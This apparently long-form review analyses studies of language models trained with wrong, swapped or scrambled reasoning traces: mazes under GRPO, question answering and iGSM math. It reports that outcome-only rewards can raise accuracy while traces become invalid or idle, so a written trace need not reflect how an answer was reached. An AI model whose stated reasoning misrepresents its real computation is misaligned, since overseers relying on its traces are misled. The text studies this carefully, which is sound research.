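In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, compares several responses to the same problem. Valmeekam and colleagues used 16 per maze. A response earns a reward R of 1 if its plan is correct and 0 if not, and its advantage is

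A = (R − mean R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

If 12 of the 16 plans are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong one about −1.73. The update makes a whole response more or less probable in proportion to its advantage, so the tokens of the trace get the same credit as the tokens of the plan. A legal search and an illegal one get the same reward if both are followed by correct plans.

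Valmeekam and colleagues ran GRPO on the small correct-trace and fully swapped models from the previous section, using 10,000 new mazes for each. The table compares each model before GRPO and at the last checkpoint, 140, when tested on the kind of maze it trained on. The last two columns, calculated from the two before them, give the number of mazes out of 100 that the model solves after a valid trace and after an invalid one.

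| Training traces and mazes | Correct plans, % | Trace validity among correct plans, % | Solved after a valid trace | Solved after an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, Wilson | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 | 77.6 → 88.0 | 2.3 → 1.6 |
| One quarter swapped, Wilson | 64.7 → 82.5 | 84.9 → 91.9 | 54.9 → 75.8 | 9.8 → 6.7 |
| One half swapped, Wilson | 61.8 → 87.9 | 81.2 → 73.6 | 50.2 → 64.7 | 11.6 → 23.2 |
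| Three quarters swapped, Wilson | 60.0 → 91.2 | 30.3 → 13.2 | 18.2 → 12.0 | 41.8 → 79.2 |
| All swapped, Wilson | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 83.3 → 99.5 |
| Correct, Searchformer-style | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 | 45.6 → 38.7 | 10.6 → 50.4 |
| All swapped, Searchformer-style | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 89.1 → 98.5 |

GRPO raises the swapped Wilson model's accuracy from 83.3% to 99.5%, but the model still never writes a valid trace. Before GRPO it was about as accurate as the correct-trace model. Afterward it leads by 10 points on Wilson mazes and by almost 20 on DFS mazes (81.9% against 62.4%). Valmeekam and colleagues don't report GRPO on an answer-only model, so we can't tell how much of the 99.5% requires writing a trace at all.

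The correct-trace model trained on Searchformer-style mazes changes most under GRPO. Its accuracy on those mazes rises from 56.2% to 89.1%, while trace validity among its correct plans falls from 81.1% to 43.4%. Valmeekam and colleagues write that validity falls to the mid-50s, but their results table gives 43.4% to 52.1% across the five test sets, a larger drop. Before GRPO, the model solved about 11 mazes in 100 after producing an invalid trace. Afterwards it solves about 50 in 100 that way, more than it solves after a valid trace.

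The Wilson-trained models don't all follow this pattern. For the quarter-swapped model, trace validity among correct plans rises on Wilson, Kruskal and DFS mazes. For the correct-trace Wilson model, it stays high or rises slightly. (Its starting figure of 97.1% differs slightly from the 97.7% reported earlier, presumably because this was a separate evaluation.) These results support Valmeekam and colleagues' statement that GRPO did not consistently improve trace validity, but not the stronger claim in their abstract that it brought no improvement.

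The conditional and joint shares need separate attention because they can move in opposite directions. After GRPO, the share of the half-swapped model's correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.2% to 73.6%, but the number of mazes it solved after a valid trace rose from about 50 to 65 in 100. Its correct plans with invalid traces increased proportionally more. The three-quarters model solved fewer mazes after a valid trace than it had before GRPO. GRPO also reversed the mixed models' accuracy ranking on Wilson mazes, and the model with the fewest swapped traces went from most to least accurate.

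### What the reward can favour

GRPO can only strengthen responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. A fully swapped model writes no valid traces, so no group of 16 contains one for the reward to favour. This nearly guarantees its 0% after GRPO. The mixed and correct-trace models are a better test of what the reward does when valid traces are available.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a condition under which an answer-only reward should favour valid traces. For a given problem, let p be the probability that the model writes a valid trace, α the probability of a right answer after a valid trace, and β the probability of a right answer after an invalid one. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. With a large group and standard deviation σ, the expected advantages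 are

valid trace: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

invalid trace: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, valid traces have a positive advantage and invalid ones a negative advantage. Wen and colleagues conclude that training then makes valid traces steadily more common. They think the condition usually holds for pretrained models, which have learned to connect sound reasoning with right answers.

The Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces seems to meet this condition easily, since the earlier results showed correct plans for about 83% of its valid traces and about 11% of its invalid ones, yet trace validity fell. This may be partly because those percentages pool easy and hard mazes, while the theorem applies to one problem at a time. The theorem also treats all invalid traces as one group, although some are much more likely than others to lead to a correct answer.

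Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes three kinds of trace for one maze. Half are valid and lead to a correct plan 80% of the time. Another 40% are garbled and never lead to one. The last 10% contain a harmless illegal step and always lead to a correct plan. Then α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, so the condition holds. The average reward is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.6 for valid traces, −1 for garbled ones and +1 for those with a harmless error. At first, valid traces and those with harmless errors both become more common as the garbled traces disappear. Once average accuracy passes 80%, valid traces are worse than average and become less common. By then β is greater than α, so the condition no longer holds.

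The record of first errors for the Searchformer-style model looks much like this. These percentages pool its responses on all five test sets.

| First error in the response | Before GRPO | Checkpoint 70 | Checkpoint 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed line | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.7 |
| Closes a cell that isn't on the open list | 18.0 | 20.9 | 40.2 |
| Explores a wall | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Legal search, but the plan doesn't match | 6.7 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
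| No error | 39.7 | 41.8 | 32.8 |

Error-free responses become slightly more common and then clearly less common, while malformed lines decrease and illegal closings more than double. Together with the accuracy scores, these figures suggest that at least half of the model's rule-breaking traces now come with a correct plan, up from about 11%, though this doesn't prove that the explanation is right.

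These traces may still be relevant to their mazes. Wall errors, which are common in the swapped model's logs of other mazes, almost disappear here. A log that closes a cell without first recording that it was opened would fail the validator but could still follow the right maze. Counts of first errors don't show whether a trace is a slightly flawed search of the right maze or is unrelated to the plan. The fall from 81.1% to 43.4% is clear evidence that validity and accuracy need not change together, but weaker evidence that the model stopped using its trace.

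### Tasks where an outcome reward does produce valid steps

Outcome training can produce valid traces in some settings, and these runs don't rule that out. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task in which the model sees the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no network of fixed depth can always do this in one step. They prove that a simple one-layer network, rewarded only for naming the right end, learns to walk along the chain link by link. The network must start with a slight preference for moving forward, and the training problems must include enough short walks, because learning practically stalls without them.

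The reward alone doesn't force this solution, because a network that moved back and forth before reaching the right end would earn the same reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small pretrained model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. It scored 96.2% on the hardest problems after training on mixed difficulties, but 52.9% after training only on hard problems. On a simpler version with a single chain of equations, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the expected steps exactly.

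The important difference between the chain task and the mazes is probably whether the model can reach the answer another way. In the chain task, some intermediate steps are unavoidable. The swapped maze models had already learned to reach correct plans after irrelevant logs, so GRPO could improve that method without needing a valid search. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that answer-only rewards also fail to make answers depend reliably on traces across a wider range of reasoning tasks.

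Evidence from ordinary math problems is harder to interpret because no exact validator exists for them. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that the traces before correct answers then had fewer errors. They call this improved coherence, which they distinguish from validity. They used GPT-4o to identify the errors, but it classified only 57.8% of a human-labelled sample correctly, so even the coherence result is uncertain.

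Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) ran the closest test of recovery from corrupted traces in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions with errors in the steps, the final answer or both, and then applied GRPO. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Average accuracy was 13.8% after fine-tuning on fully corrupted data and 43.6% after fine-tuning on clean data, but GRPO brought both to about 60%. Fine-tuning on eight three-line addition examples, all with wrong sums, before GRPO gave 69.3%, while GRPO without any fine-tuning reached only 35.0%.

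Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a solution and that reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that works. Their accuracy results fit that account but measure only the final answers, so a model that had replaced its bad steps with good ones would get the same score as one that had learned to answer correctly despite the bad steps.

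## Question answering with deliberately wrong intermediate steps

Bhambri and colleagues trained models on wrong traces for questions about a passage of text. They released a preprint in May 2025 and published the final version in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Unlike the swapped search logs in the maze experiments, which had nothing to do with their mazes, these traces are about the right question. They misdescribe it but still contain some information.

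### A trace in two steps

In each problem, the model reads a set of facts and a question that some of the facts answer. Bhambri and colleagues use rules to build the trace. The first step, classification, names the type of question, and the second, information retrieval, quotes the fact or facts needed to answer it.

One example lists nine dated facts about Morus Hasratyan and asks where else he worked during his time at Haigazian University. He was there from 1965 to 1966 and worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum. The question type is "during", meaning one period lies entirely inside the other. A correct trace names that relation and quotes the fact about the museum.

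In a wrong trace, both intermediate steps are incorrect but the final answer is right. After training on such traces, the Llama model labels the relation "overlap" and quotes a job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959, about six years before Hasratyan joined Haigazian. It then gives the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia. The Qwen model trained on wrong traces quotes a job at a Lisbon university institute that isn't among the nine facts.

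At test time, the two steps are scored separately, and a trace is valid only if both are correct. On the Hasratyan question, the Qwen model trained on correct traces gives the relation as "equal" but quotes the museum fact, so its trace is invalid even though it contains the answer.

### Accuracy on three datasets

The Hasratyan question comes from CoTempQA, which Su, Li and colleagues (2024) built from dated facts in Wikidata for *Living in the Moment*. It has four question types, "equal", "overlap", "during" and "mix", and Bhambri and colleagues use 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing. Microsoft's MARCO pairs questions that people typed into Bing with web passages for answering them. The study uses 5,000 of these questions for training and 1,000 for testing, divided equally among five categories. Facebook's bAbI contains simple reading-comprehension problems in 20 categories,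 of which the study uses 11, with 3,773 problems for training and 376 for testing.

The models are Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, two small pretrained chat models. Fine-tuning goes through each training set three times and uses QLoRA, a memory-saving form of the LoRA method used in the Qwen3-8B maze run. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Prompting" means asking the model without fine-tuning it.

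| Dataset and model | Prompting | Answer-only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTempQA, Qwen | 6.4 | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTempQA, Llama | 7.5 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MARCO, Qwen | 0 | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama | 1.7 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen | 0 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama | 12.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Low prompting scores may again reflect the answer format more than ability, since Qwen's score on bAbI rises from 0% to 97.9% after brief training on answers alone.

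Models trained on wrong traces answered more accurately than those trained on correct traces in three of Bhambri and colleagues' six comparisons, with both models on CoTempQA and with Qwen on bAbI, where the difference was less than a point. In the other three, training on wrong traces lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 8.2 points. Bhambri and colleagues nevertheless list as a main finding that wrong traces led to more accurate answers, and they further conclude that the correctness of training traces doesn't matter. The second conclusion is too strong, although models trained on wrong traces clearly can still answer many questions.

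The step scores, again in percent, are harder to interpret.

| Dataset and model | Question type, correct-trace model | Question type, wrong-trace model | Facts, correct-trace model | Facts, wrong-trace model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTempQA, Qwen | 47.1 | 20.4 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| CoTempQA, Llama | 39.1 | 18.8 | 79.4 | 73.6 |
| MARCO, Qwen | 60.4 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 52.5 |
| MARCO, Llama | 59.9 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 43.9 |
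| bAbI, Qwen | 61.7 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 0 |
| bAbI, Llama | 61.7 | 3.5 | 24.7 | 0 |

The Llama model trained on wrong traces gets credit for quoting the right fact on 73.6% of CoTempQA questions, though its training traces were supposed to quote a wrong fact every time. On MARCO, both wrong-trace models even beat the correct-trace models at retrieval. The score may be lenient and give credit for similar wording, which all the facts about one person share, or some of the "wrong" training facts may have been acceptable. The models may also really quote the right fact this often, but then many of their correct answers follow a trace that contains the answer and gets only the question type wrong. In each case, CoTempQA and MARCO are weaker evidence than the Hasratyan example suggests. The bAbI scores don't have this problem, since neither wrong-trace model ever retrieves the right set of facts there.

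### Whether the wrong traces did any work

On CoTempQA, the wrong-trace model beats the answer-only model by 3.6 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. With 950 test questions, the standard error of such a difference is a little over 2 points. The tables also give only one score per condition, so neither lead is strong evidence that training on wrong traces helps. On bAbI, wrong traces reduce accuracy by 2.7 points for Qwen and 10.3 for Llama, and the Llama loss is well beyond what chance would explain.

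Training on wrong traces produces only one large gain, raising Qwen's score on MARCO from 3.4% with answer-only training to 20.3%. But the answer-only score looks like the result of a failed run. Llama, the smaller model, scores 33.4% with the same answer-only training, and nothing in the task explains a tenfold gap between two models that perform alike on bAbI. Correct traces also raise Qwen's score, to 26.3%. The most likely explanation is that training on any trace in a fixed format corrected whatever had gone wrong with Qwen's answers, so the gain is weak evidence about how useful wrong steps are.

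Correct traces don't help much either. They lower accuracy on CoTempQA and bAbI for both models, and on MARCO they leave Llama's accuracy unchanged. If a model can answer directly and gains nothing from a correct trace, we shouldn't expect a wrong trace to lower its accuracy much. The experiment therefore mostly tests wrong steps on problems that these models didn't need steps to solve.

The simplest explanation for the CoTempQA and bAbI results is that the wrong-trace model answers from the passage, as the answer-only model must. Bhambri and colleagues similarly suggest on their project page that models learn the structure of the trace and ignore its meaning. The accuracy figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

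### Correct traces followed by wrong answers

The correct-trace models also fail in the opposite way, by writing a valid trace and then a wrong answer. For Llama, a wrong answer follows 51.8% of the valid traces on CoTempQA, 94.76% on MARCO and 5.5% on bAbI. For Qwen, the figures are 42.76%, 93.11% and 4.49%.

These are shares of the valid traces, so they mean little without the matching shares for invalid ones. Bhambri and colleagues give enough other percentages to work out the counts. For the Llama model trained on correct traces they are:

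| | CoTempQA | MARCO | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trace, right answer | 174 | 10 | 86 |
| Valid trace, wrong answer | 187 | 181 | 5 |
| Invalid trace, right answer | 244 | 327 | 269 |
| Invalid trace, wrong answer | 345 | 482 | 16 |
| Accuracy after a valid trace | 48.2% | 5.2% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy after an invalid trace | 41.4% | 40.4% | 94.4% |

(The CoTempQA counts give an overall accuracy of 44.0%, not 39.6%. The published scores for that dataset look like plain averages over the four question types, which give the rarer types more weight.)

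On bAbI, the model answers correctly about 94% of the time whether or not its trace is valid, so the 5.5% is just its ordinary error rate. With only five such cases, a relationship would be hard to detect.

CoTempQA is the more interesting case because a valid trace there practically states the answer. A model that has just quoted "works for History Museum of Armenia" only has to copy the name. If it then names somewhere else, that is more direct evidence against reliance on the trace than a right answer after a wrong trace. Llama appears to fail in this way on 187 of 361 valid traces, though some of these failures may be scoring artifacts. A lenient retrieval score would count some traces as valid when they quote the wrong fact, and a wrong answer would be expected after such a trace. Questions with several right answers could also produce artifacts. In their own tests, Su, Li and colleagues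 count a response as correct only if it matches all the right answers, and Bhambri and colleagues don't state whether they do the same.

About 62% of Llama's traces on CoTempQA are invalid, but only about 21% fail on retrieval. So in roughly two thirds of the invalid traces, the only error is the name of the relation. When the answer that follows is right, it may well come from the fact the trace quotes, which is relevant to the question. These cases count as decoupled under the given definition of validity, but that doesn't show whether the answers depend on the traces.

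On their project page, Bhambri and colleagues report chi-squared values of 0.34 and 2.93, both below the usual significance threshold of 3.841, and conclude that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent. A value below the threshold only means that the test found no clear association, which is weaker than showing there is none. The two values also can't describe every condition, because when the same test is applied to the Llama counts above, trace and answer correctness look independent only for bAbI. CoTempQA gives about 4.2, a small positive association just over the threshold, and MARCO gives about 86, a strong negative one.

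### The headline figure of 28%

Bhambri and colleagues report in their published abstract that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test-set problems. Taken literally, this is the share of all test problems that had both a correct trace and a correct answer. On the project page, they write that correct traces lead to correct answers "only 28% of the time", which makes the figure the share of problems with a correct trace that were also answered correctly.

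The preprint's numbers don't support the conditional version of the claim. After a valid trace, the two correct-trace models answer correctly 48% to 57% of the time on CoTempQA, 5% to 7% on MARCO and about 95% on bAbI. The rate is about 41% or 42% when the three datasets are pooled.

Bhambri and colleagues don't identify the count behind the 28%. The closest match among the preprint's results is the Qwen model on CoTempQA, whose percentages imply that 261 of 950 problems (27.5%) had both a valid trace and a right answer. If that is the source, the figure is low largely because the model wrote a valid trace for only 48% of the problems. Of those valid traces, 57% were followed by a right answer, so the 28% doesn't mean that valid traces were followed by wrong answers 72% of the time.

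The abstract's other main finding is that training on traces from DeepSeek's R1 gave the most accurate models, but 100 study participants rated those traces the least interpretable kind (3.39 out of 5, against 4.86 for correct two-step traces).

### Does the answer metric explain MARCO?

The MARCO result is so extreme that the scoring may be at fault. *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) describes answers that human editors wrote in their own words, often in full sentences. For the query "tablespoon in cup", for example, the dataset may hold both "16" and the rewritten answer "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." A program that required an exact match with one would reject the other. According to *S-Net* (2017), the dataset's official metrics are BLEU and ROUGE-L, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Bhambri and colleagues instead report accuracy, without stating how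 they matched answers.

If the scoring required an exact match, that would explain the low scores overall, with no model above 34%. By itself, it wouldn't explain why accuracy was 5.2% after valid traces and 40.4% after invalid ones, because a strict rule should reject good paraphrases in both groups. It could produce this gap only if valid traces were concentrated on questions whose answers are hard to match.

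MARCO, by Bajaj and colleagues, includes questions that none of the supplied passages can answer, for which the expected response is "No Answer Present". That phrase is easy to match exactly, but the retrieval step has no supporting passage to quote. If the sample includes such questions, they could supply many right answers after traces that count as invalid. Descriptive questions would tend to produce wrong answers after valid traces, since a model can find the right passage and still have little chance of reproducing an editor's long answer word for word. The passage labels are also incomplete, so a trace may quote a good passage and fail the check.

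So the metric, combined with the mix of questions, is probably a large part of the explanation, but the published details aren't enough to confirm this. Until someone rescores the answers by meaning, the 94.76% is poor evidence that models ignore valid traces.

### What a reliably wrong step gives away

Bhambri and colleagues take correct answers after wrong traces as evidence that the model may not use the trace to reach its answer. But because their wrong traces are always wrong by design, the model can still use them to rule out whatever fact they quote.

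How much this helps depends on the number of candidates. Suppose n facts are equally likely to contain the answer, exactly one of them does, and the trace quotes one of the others at random. The chance of picking the right fact then rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1), and the information gained is

log₂(n / (n − 1)) bits

In the Hasratyan problem, eight facts remain after setting aside the one in the question. Ruling out Cranwell raises the chance of a correct guess from 12.5% to 14.3%. That is 0.19 of the 3 bits needed to identify one fact in eight, so exclusion alone can't explain how the model finds the museum. With only two possible answers, though, naming the wrong one would reveal the right one. CoTempQA has four question types and MARCO has five, so ruling out one type falls between these extremes.

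At test time, the model has to write the wrong step itself. To avoid the right fact every time, it must first work out which fact is right, much as a student needs to know the answers to score zero on a long multiple-choice test. A wrong step could therefore come from a correct computation, and the model could use the result of that computation when it generates later tokens.

The step scores show that this does happen, at least for question types. MARCO's five categories are equally common in the test set, so a model that named one without reading the question would be right 20% of the time. The wrong-trace Qwen model is right only 6.9% of the time, which is far too low for chance, so it must have learned a good deal about which category is correct in order to avoid it. The Llama model scores exactly 20.0%, as it would if it printed the same category for every question, so its labels may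 carry no information.

Qwen's wrong-trace model beats the answer-only model on MARCO, but this is weak evidence that its answers use those labels, because the answer-only baseline appears to have failed. Knowing that a question is not about a location would also do little to help a model find the answer in a web passage.

A direct test would be to edit a wrong-trace model's trace so that it quotes the right fact. The model's answer would stay the same if it ignores the trace, shift toward the right answer if it copies from the trace, and shift away from the right answer if it has learned to rule out the quoted fact. Bhambri and colleagues report no such edits. Ordinary Qwen3 models do respond to the content of their traces. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), replacing the right answer in the trace with a wrong one made 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers wrong.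 But those models hadn't been trained on traces that were always wrong, and such training could teach a model to ignore the quoted fact or avoid it.

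## Grade-school math with other problems' solutions and with scrambled steps

The question-answering models could mostly answer without a trace, so they couldn't show what happens when a problem is too long to solve without written steps. Puduppully and colleagues tested this with synthetic word problems of adjustable length, whose solutions a program can check. They trained some models on solutions to other problems and others on solutions with a scrambled opening. Neither kind of model wrote any valid traces in testing. Training on lightly scrambled solutions still made long problems much easier for the models, but training on solutions to other problems didn't help.

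### The manatee problem

The problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built to study how models learn grade-school math. Each problem describes quantities in a small hierarchy, such as habitats that contain animals and animals that contain organs. One example gives four facts, put here in plainer words:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
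- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The correct trace takes five steps and gives each quantity a one-letter name.

| Step | Quantity | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| 2 | Manatees per salt marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
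| 3 | Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
| 4 | Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| 5 | Organs per salt marsh | z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

The last two results look wrong because all arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The sum 21 + 18 is 39, which leaves 16, and 21 × 16 is 336, which leaves 14. Ye and colleagues chose this rule so that large numbers wouldn't cause mistakes. The hard part is then finding the right steps and their order. The model has to leave out the walruses and infer the totals in steps 4 and 5 from the hierarchy, since the problem never mentions those totals.

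The dependency graph shows which quantities each step needs:

```
w ---> A ---> Q ---> m ---> z
|      |             ^      ^
+------|-------------+      |
       +--------------------+
```

The measure of difficulty is the number of operations. Stating a constant, copying a value and combining two numbers each count as one, so the manatee problem has five, all of which must happen one after another. In other problems, some operations don't depend on each other, so the count is only a rough measure of how many steps must happen in sequence.

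After parsing a trace, the checker tests its names, inputs, arithmetic and final quantity. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail on arithmetic. Computing m as A + w instead of Q + w would fail on inputs, even though A and Q are both 21.

A random guess among the 23 possible answers is right 4.3% of the time, but a model that always answers 0 scores about 15%. Zero is a common answer because multiplying by zero gives zero, which then carries through later multiplications. A score near 15% is therefore not evidence that a model can solve the problems.

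Puduppully and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 124 million parameters from random starting weights, in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each was trained on about 51 million newly generated problems of up to 15 operations, and the models differed only in the traces paired with those problems. The test set has six levels of 4,096 problems each. One level mixes problems of 1 to 15 operations, and the other five contain problems of exactly 15, 20, 21, 22 and 23 operations, respectively.

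### Training on other problems' solutions

The swapped model trained on solutions borrowed from independently generated problems. On the mixed test set, this model answered 81.7% of problems correctly, compared with 87.6% for the answer-only model and 100% for the correct-trace model. The 81.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly half of the mixed set consists of problems with four operations or fewer, and the answer-only model solves all of those. Splitting the results by operation count gives a clearer picture (percentages of right answers):

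| Operations | Correct traces | Answer-only | Swapped | Swapped, same operation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 89.2 | 91.4 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 58.2 | 36.6 | 44.3 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 40.9 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 24.7 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 16.1 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 17.1 |

(The rows for 6 to 12 operations rest on 127 to 325 problems each, so differences of a few points there mean little.)

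On problems with five or more operations, the swapped model scores below the answer-only model at every count in the training range, and the gap is more than 21 points at ten operations. The irrelevant trace doesn't help this network, and training on it seems to do some harm. This may be because the swapped model has to use part of its capacity to write plausible solutions to other problems. The results include only one answer-only run, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

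The small maze models showed the opposite pattern. Training on swapped traces worked far better than training on answers alone, and it still helped on unfamiliar mazes. The form of the answer probably explains part of the difference. The answer-only maze model could rely on following corridors, but an iGSM answer is a single number, so there is no similar shortcut for the extra text to prevent.

Two of the swapped model's outputs show how unrelated its traces are to its answers. In one problem, a bass has 11 of a certain bone, a shark has the same number of another bone, and the question is how many bones a shark has. In the other, a newt enclosure has 13 Gila monsters and 4 more skinks than Gila monsters, and the question is how many animals it has. For both problems, the model wrote the same three steps about ingredients in canned peas and canned broth, with every value equal to 0 and only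 two letter names changed. It then correctly answered 11 to the first problem and 7 to the second (13 + 17 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23).

The readable content of those traces doesn't explain why the two answers differ, so the model must have worked them out from the questions. The choice of letters could in principle carry a hidden signal, but the letters in the training solutions are random, so training had no signal of this kind for the model to learn. We can call such a trace idle, meaning that its content contributes nothing to the answer. Puduppully and colleagues call it "pure ritual".

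A borrowed solution might also fail to help because it is too short, since a three-step trace gives the network little extra room to compute on a problem that needs fifteen steps. The last column of the table shows the result of testing this with a second swapped model, whose borrowed solutions always had as many operations as the real ones. It scored 81.4% on the mixed set, practically the same as the first swapped model, so matching the length did not noticeably help when the solution was for a different problem.

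### Why long problems expose an idle trace

These models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the computation for a token can use results computed for earlier tokens at the layer below. Within the stack, information from the question can therefore only move up on its way to the answer. It returns to the bottom layer only when the model writes a token, which becomes input for the tokens after it.

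In the manatee problem, A depends on w, Q on A, m on Q, and z on m. If a model writes "A = 21", it can read the 21 as input and start the next step from its first layer. If it writes nothing useful, it has to compute the whole chain in one pass through its layers. Irrelevant tokens allow more parallel computation, but a line about canned peas brings no information about manatees back to the first layer, so it doesn't let the model compute a longer chain of dependent steps.

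He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove a general version of this argument. If someone replaces a model's trace with filler, or with any other text that doesn't depend on the original trace's contents, the model's accuracy can't exceed the best that a fixed-depth computation could achieve on that task, however it was trained. A swapped trace meets this condition to the extent that it is unrelated to the question. They also trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a mathematical group, a task whose ceiling is known. Without a trace, accuracy held up only while a single pass could keep track of the input, and it held up longer in networks with more layers.

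The theorem describes what happens as problems keep growing, so it doesn't predict the operation count at which a 12-layer model should start to fail. Layers are also a poor unit for counting steps, because one layer may handle more than one step of a word problem, as Ye and colleagues caution. Consistent with this, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates that one pass through Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, can perform at most 4,490 elementary operations in sequence.

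Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that depth is the limiting factor. They trained models without traces to add up lists of three-digit numbers. A 12-layer model was right every time. A 2-layer model scored 85.8% on lists of 8 numbers and 38.8% on lists of 32. A single layer applied twelve times in a row scored at least 99.6% on both, with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's parameters. This suggests that the 2-layer model was limited more by its depth than by its size.

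The iGSM scores fit this account. The answer-only and swapped models do well on short problems, but their accuracy falls steadily as the number of operations rises, and by 20 operations it is close to the score for always answering zero. The correct-trace model, which feeds its results back as input at every step, still solves 83.3% of problems with 20 operations.

Part of the decline within the training range may also be due to the rarity of long problems in the training data. In the recipe that Ye and colleagues describe, the generator draws two random numbers and uses the smaller one as the operation count. If both numbers run from 1 to 15, only one problem in 225 has 15 operations. The correct-trace model had equally little practice on such problems and still solved 98.8% of them, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. But a model that must learn a fifteen-step computation as one piece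 may need far more examples than a model that learns single steps and combines them. Training the answer-only model on more long problems would show how much of its decline is due to depth.

Puduppully and colleagues use the serial argument to explain why training on swapped traces still works on unfamiliar mazes but fails on longer arithmetic problems. The unfamiliar mazes have new wall layouts but the same grid size, while a problem with 20 operations needs more sequential work than any training problem.

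### Solutions with a scrambled opening

The shuffled models trained on the correct solution to each problem, with a set share of its opening sentences scrambled into a single block. At 30%, steps 1 and 2 of the manatee solution are scrambled. The block still contains w, 18, A and 21, but its word order no longer shows which value belongs to which name. Steps 3 to 5 follow intact, beginning with Q = A = 21. The models learn to write a similar scrambled block followed by well-formed steps. The checker rejects every such trace because it can't parse the block.

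| Sentences scrambled | Mixed, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct traces) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No trace (answer-only) | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

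With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solves 74.9% of the problems with 15 operations, three times as many as the answer-only model. A second run from different starting weights scored 69.4%, so the advantage is far larger than the difference between runs. Trace validity is 0% for both this model and the swapped model, so it doesn't distinguish them, even though scrambled traces raise accuracy on long problems by about 50 points and swapped traces don't raise it at all.

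The outputs suggest how the scrambled trace can help. In one problem about supermarkets, the model writes a jumble of names, letters and numbers that includes B, K, 13 and 22. Its first readable step then uses B = 13, and a later one uses K = 22. Both are correct values of quantities that the solution needs at those points, and the final answer is right. (Puduppully and colleagues' note on this example attaches the 13 to the wrong quantity. By the problem's own equations, it is the number of supermarkets in Wall Street.)

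A second output shows the same process going wrong. The model needs the number of Parmesan cheeses in a certain supermarket, which is 19, but it takes the value of a different quantity, 5, from the block. It therefore gets 5 + 14 = 19 instead of 19 + 14 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 10. The arithmetic in all the later steps is right, and the model answers 19 instead of 10. The wrong number in the trace carried through to the answer, as we'd expect if the answer depends on the trace. A mistake in the swapped model's steps about canned broth would not have changed its answer.

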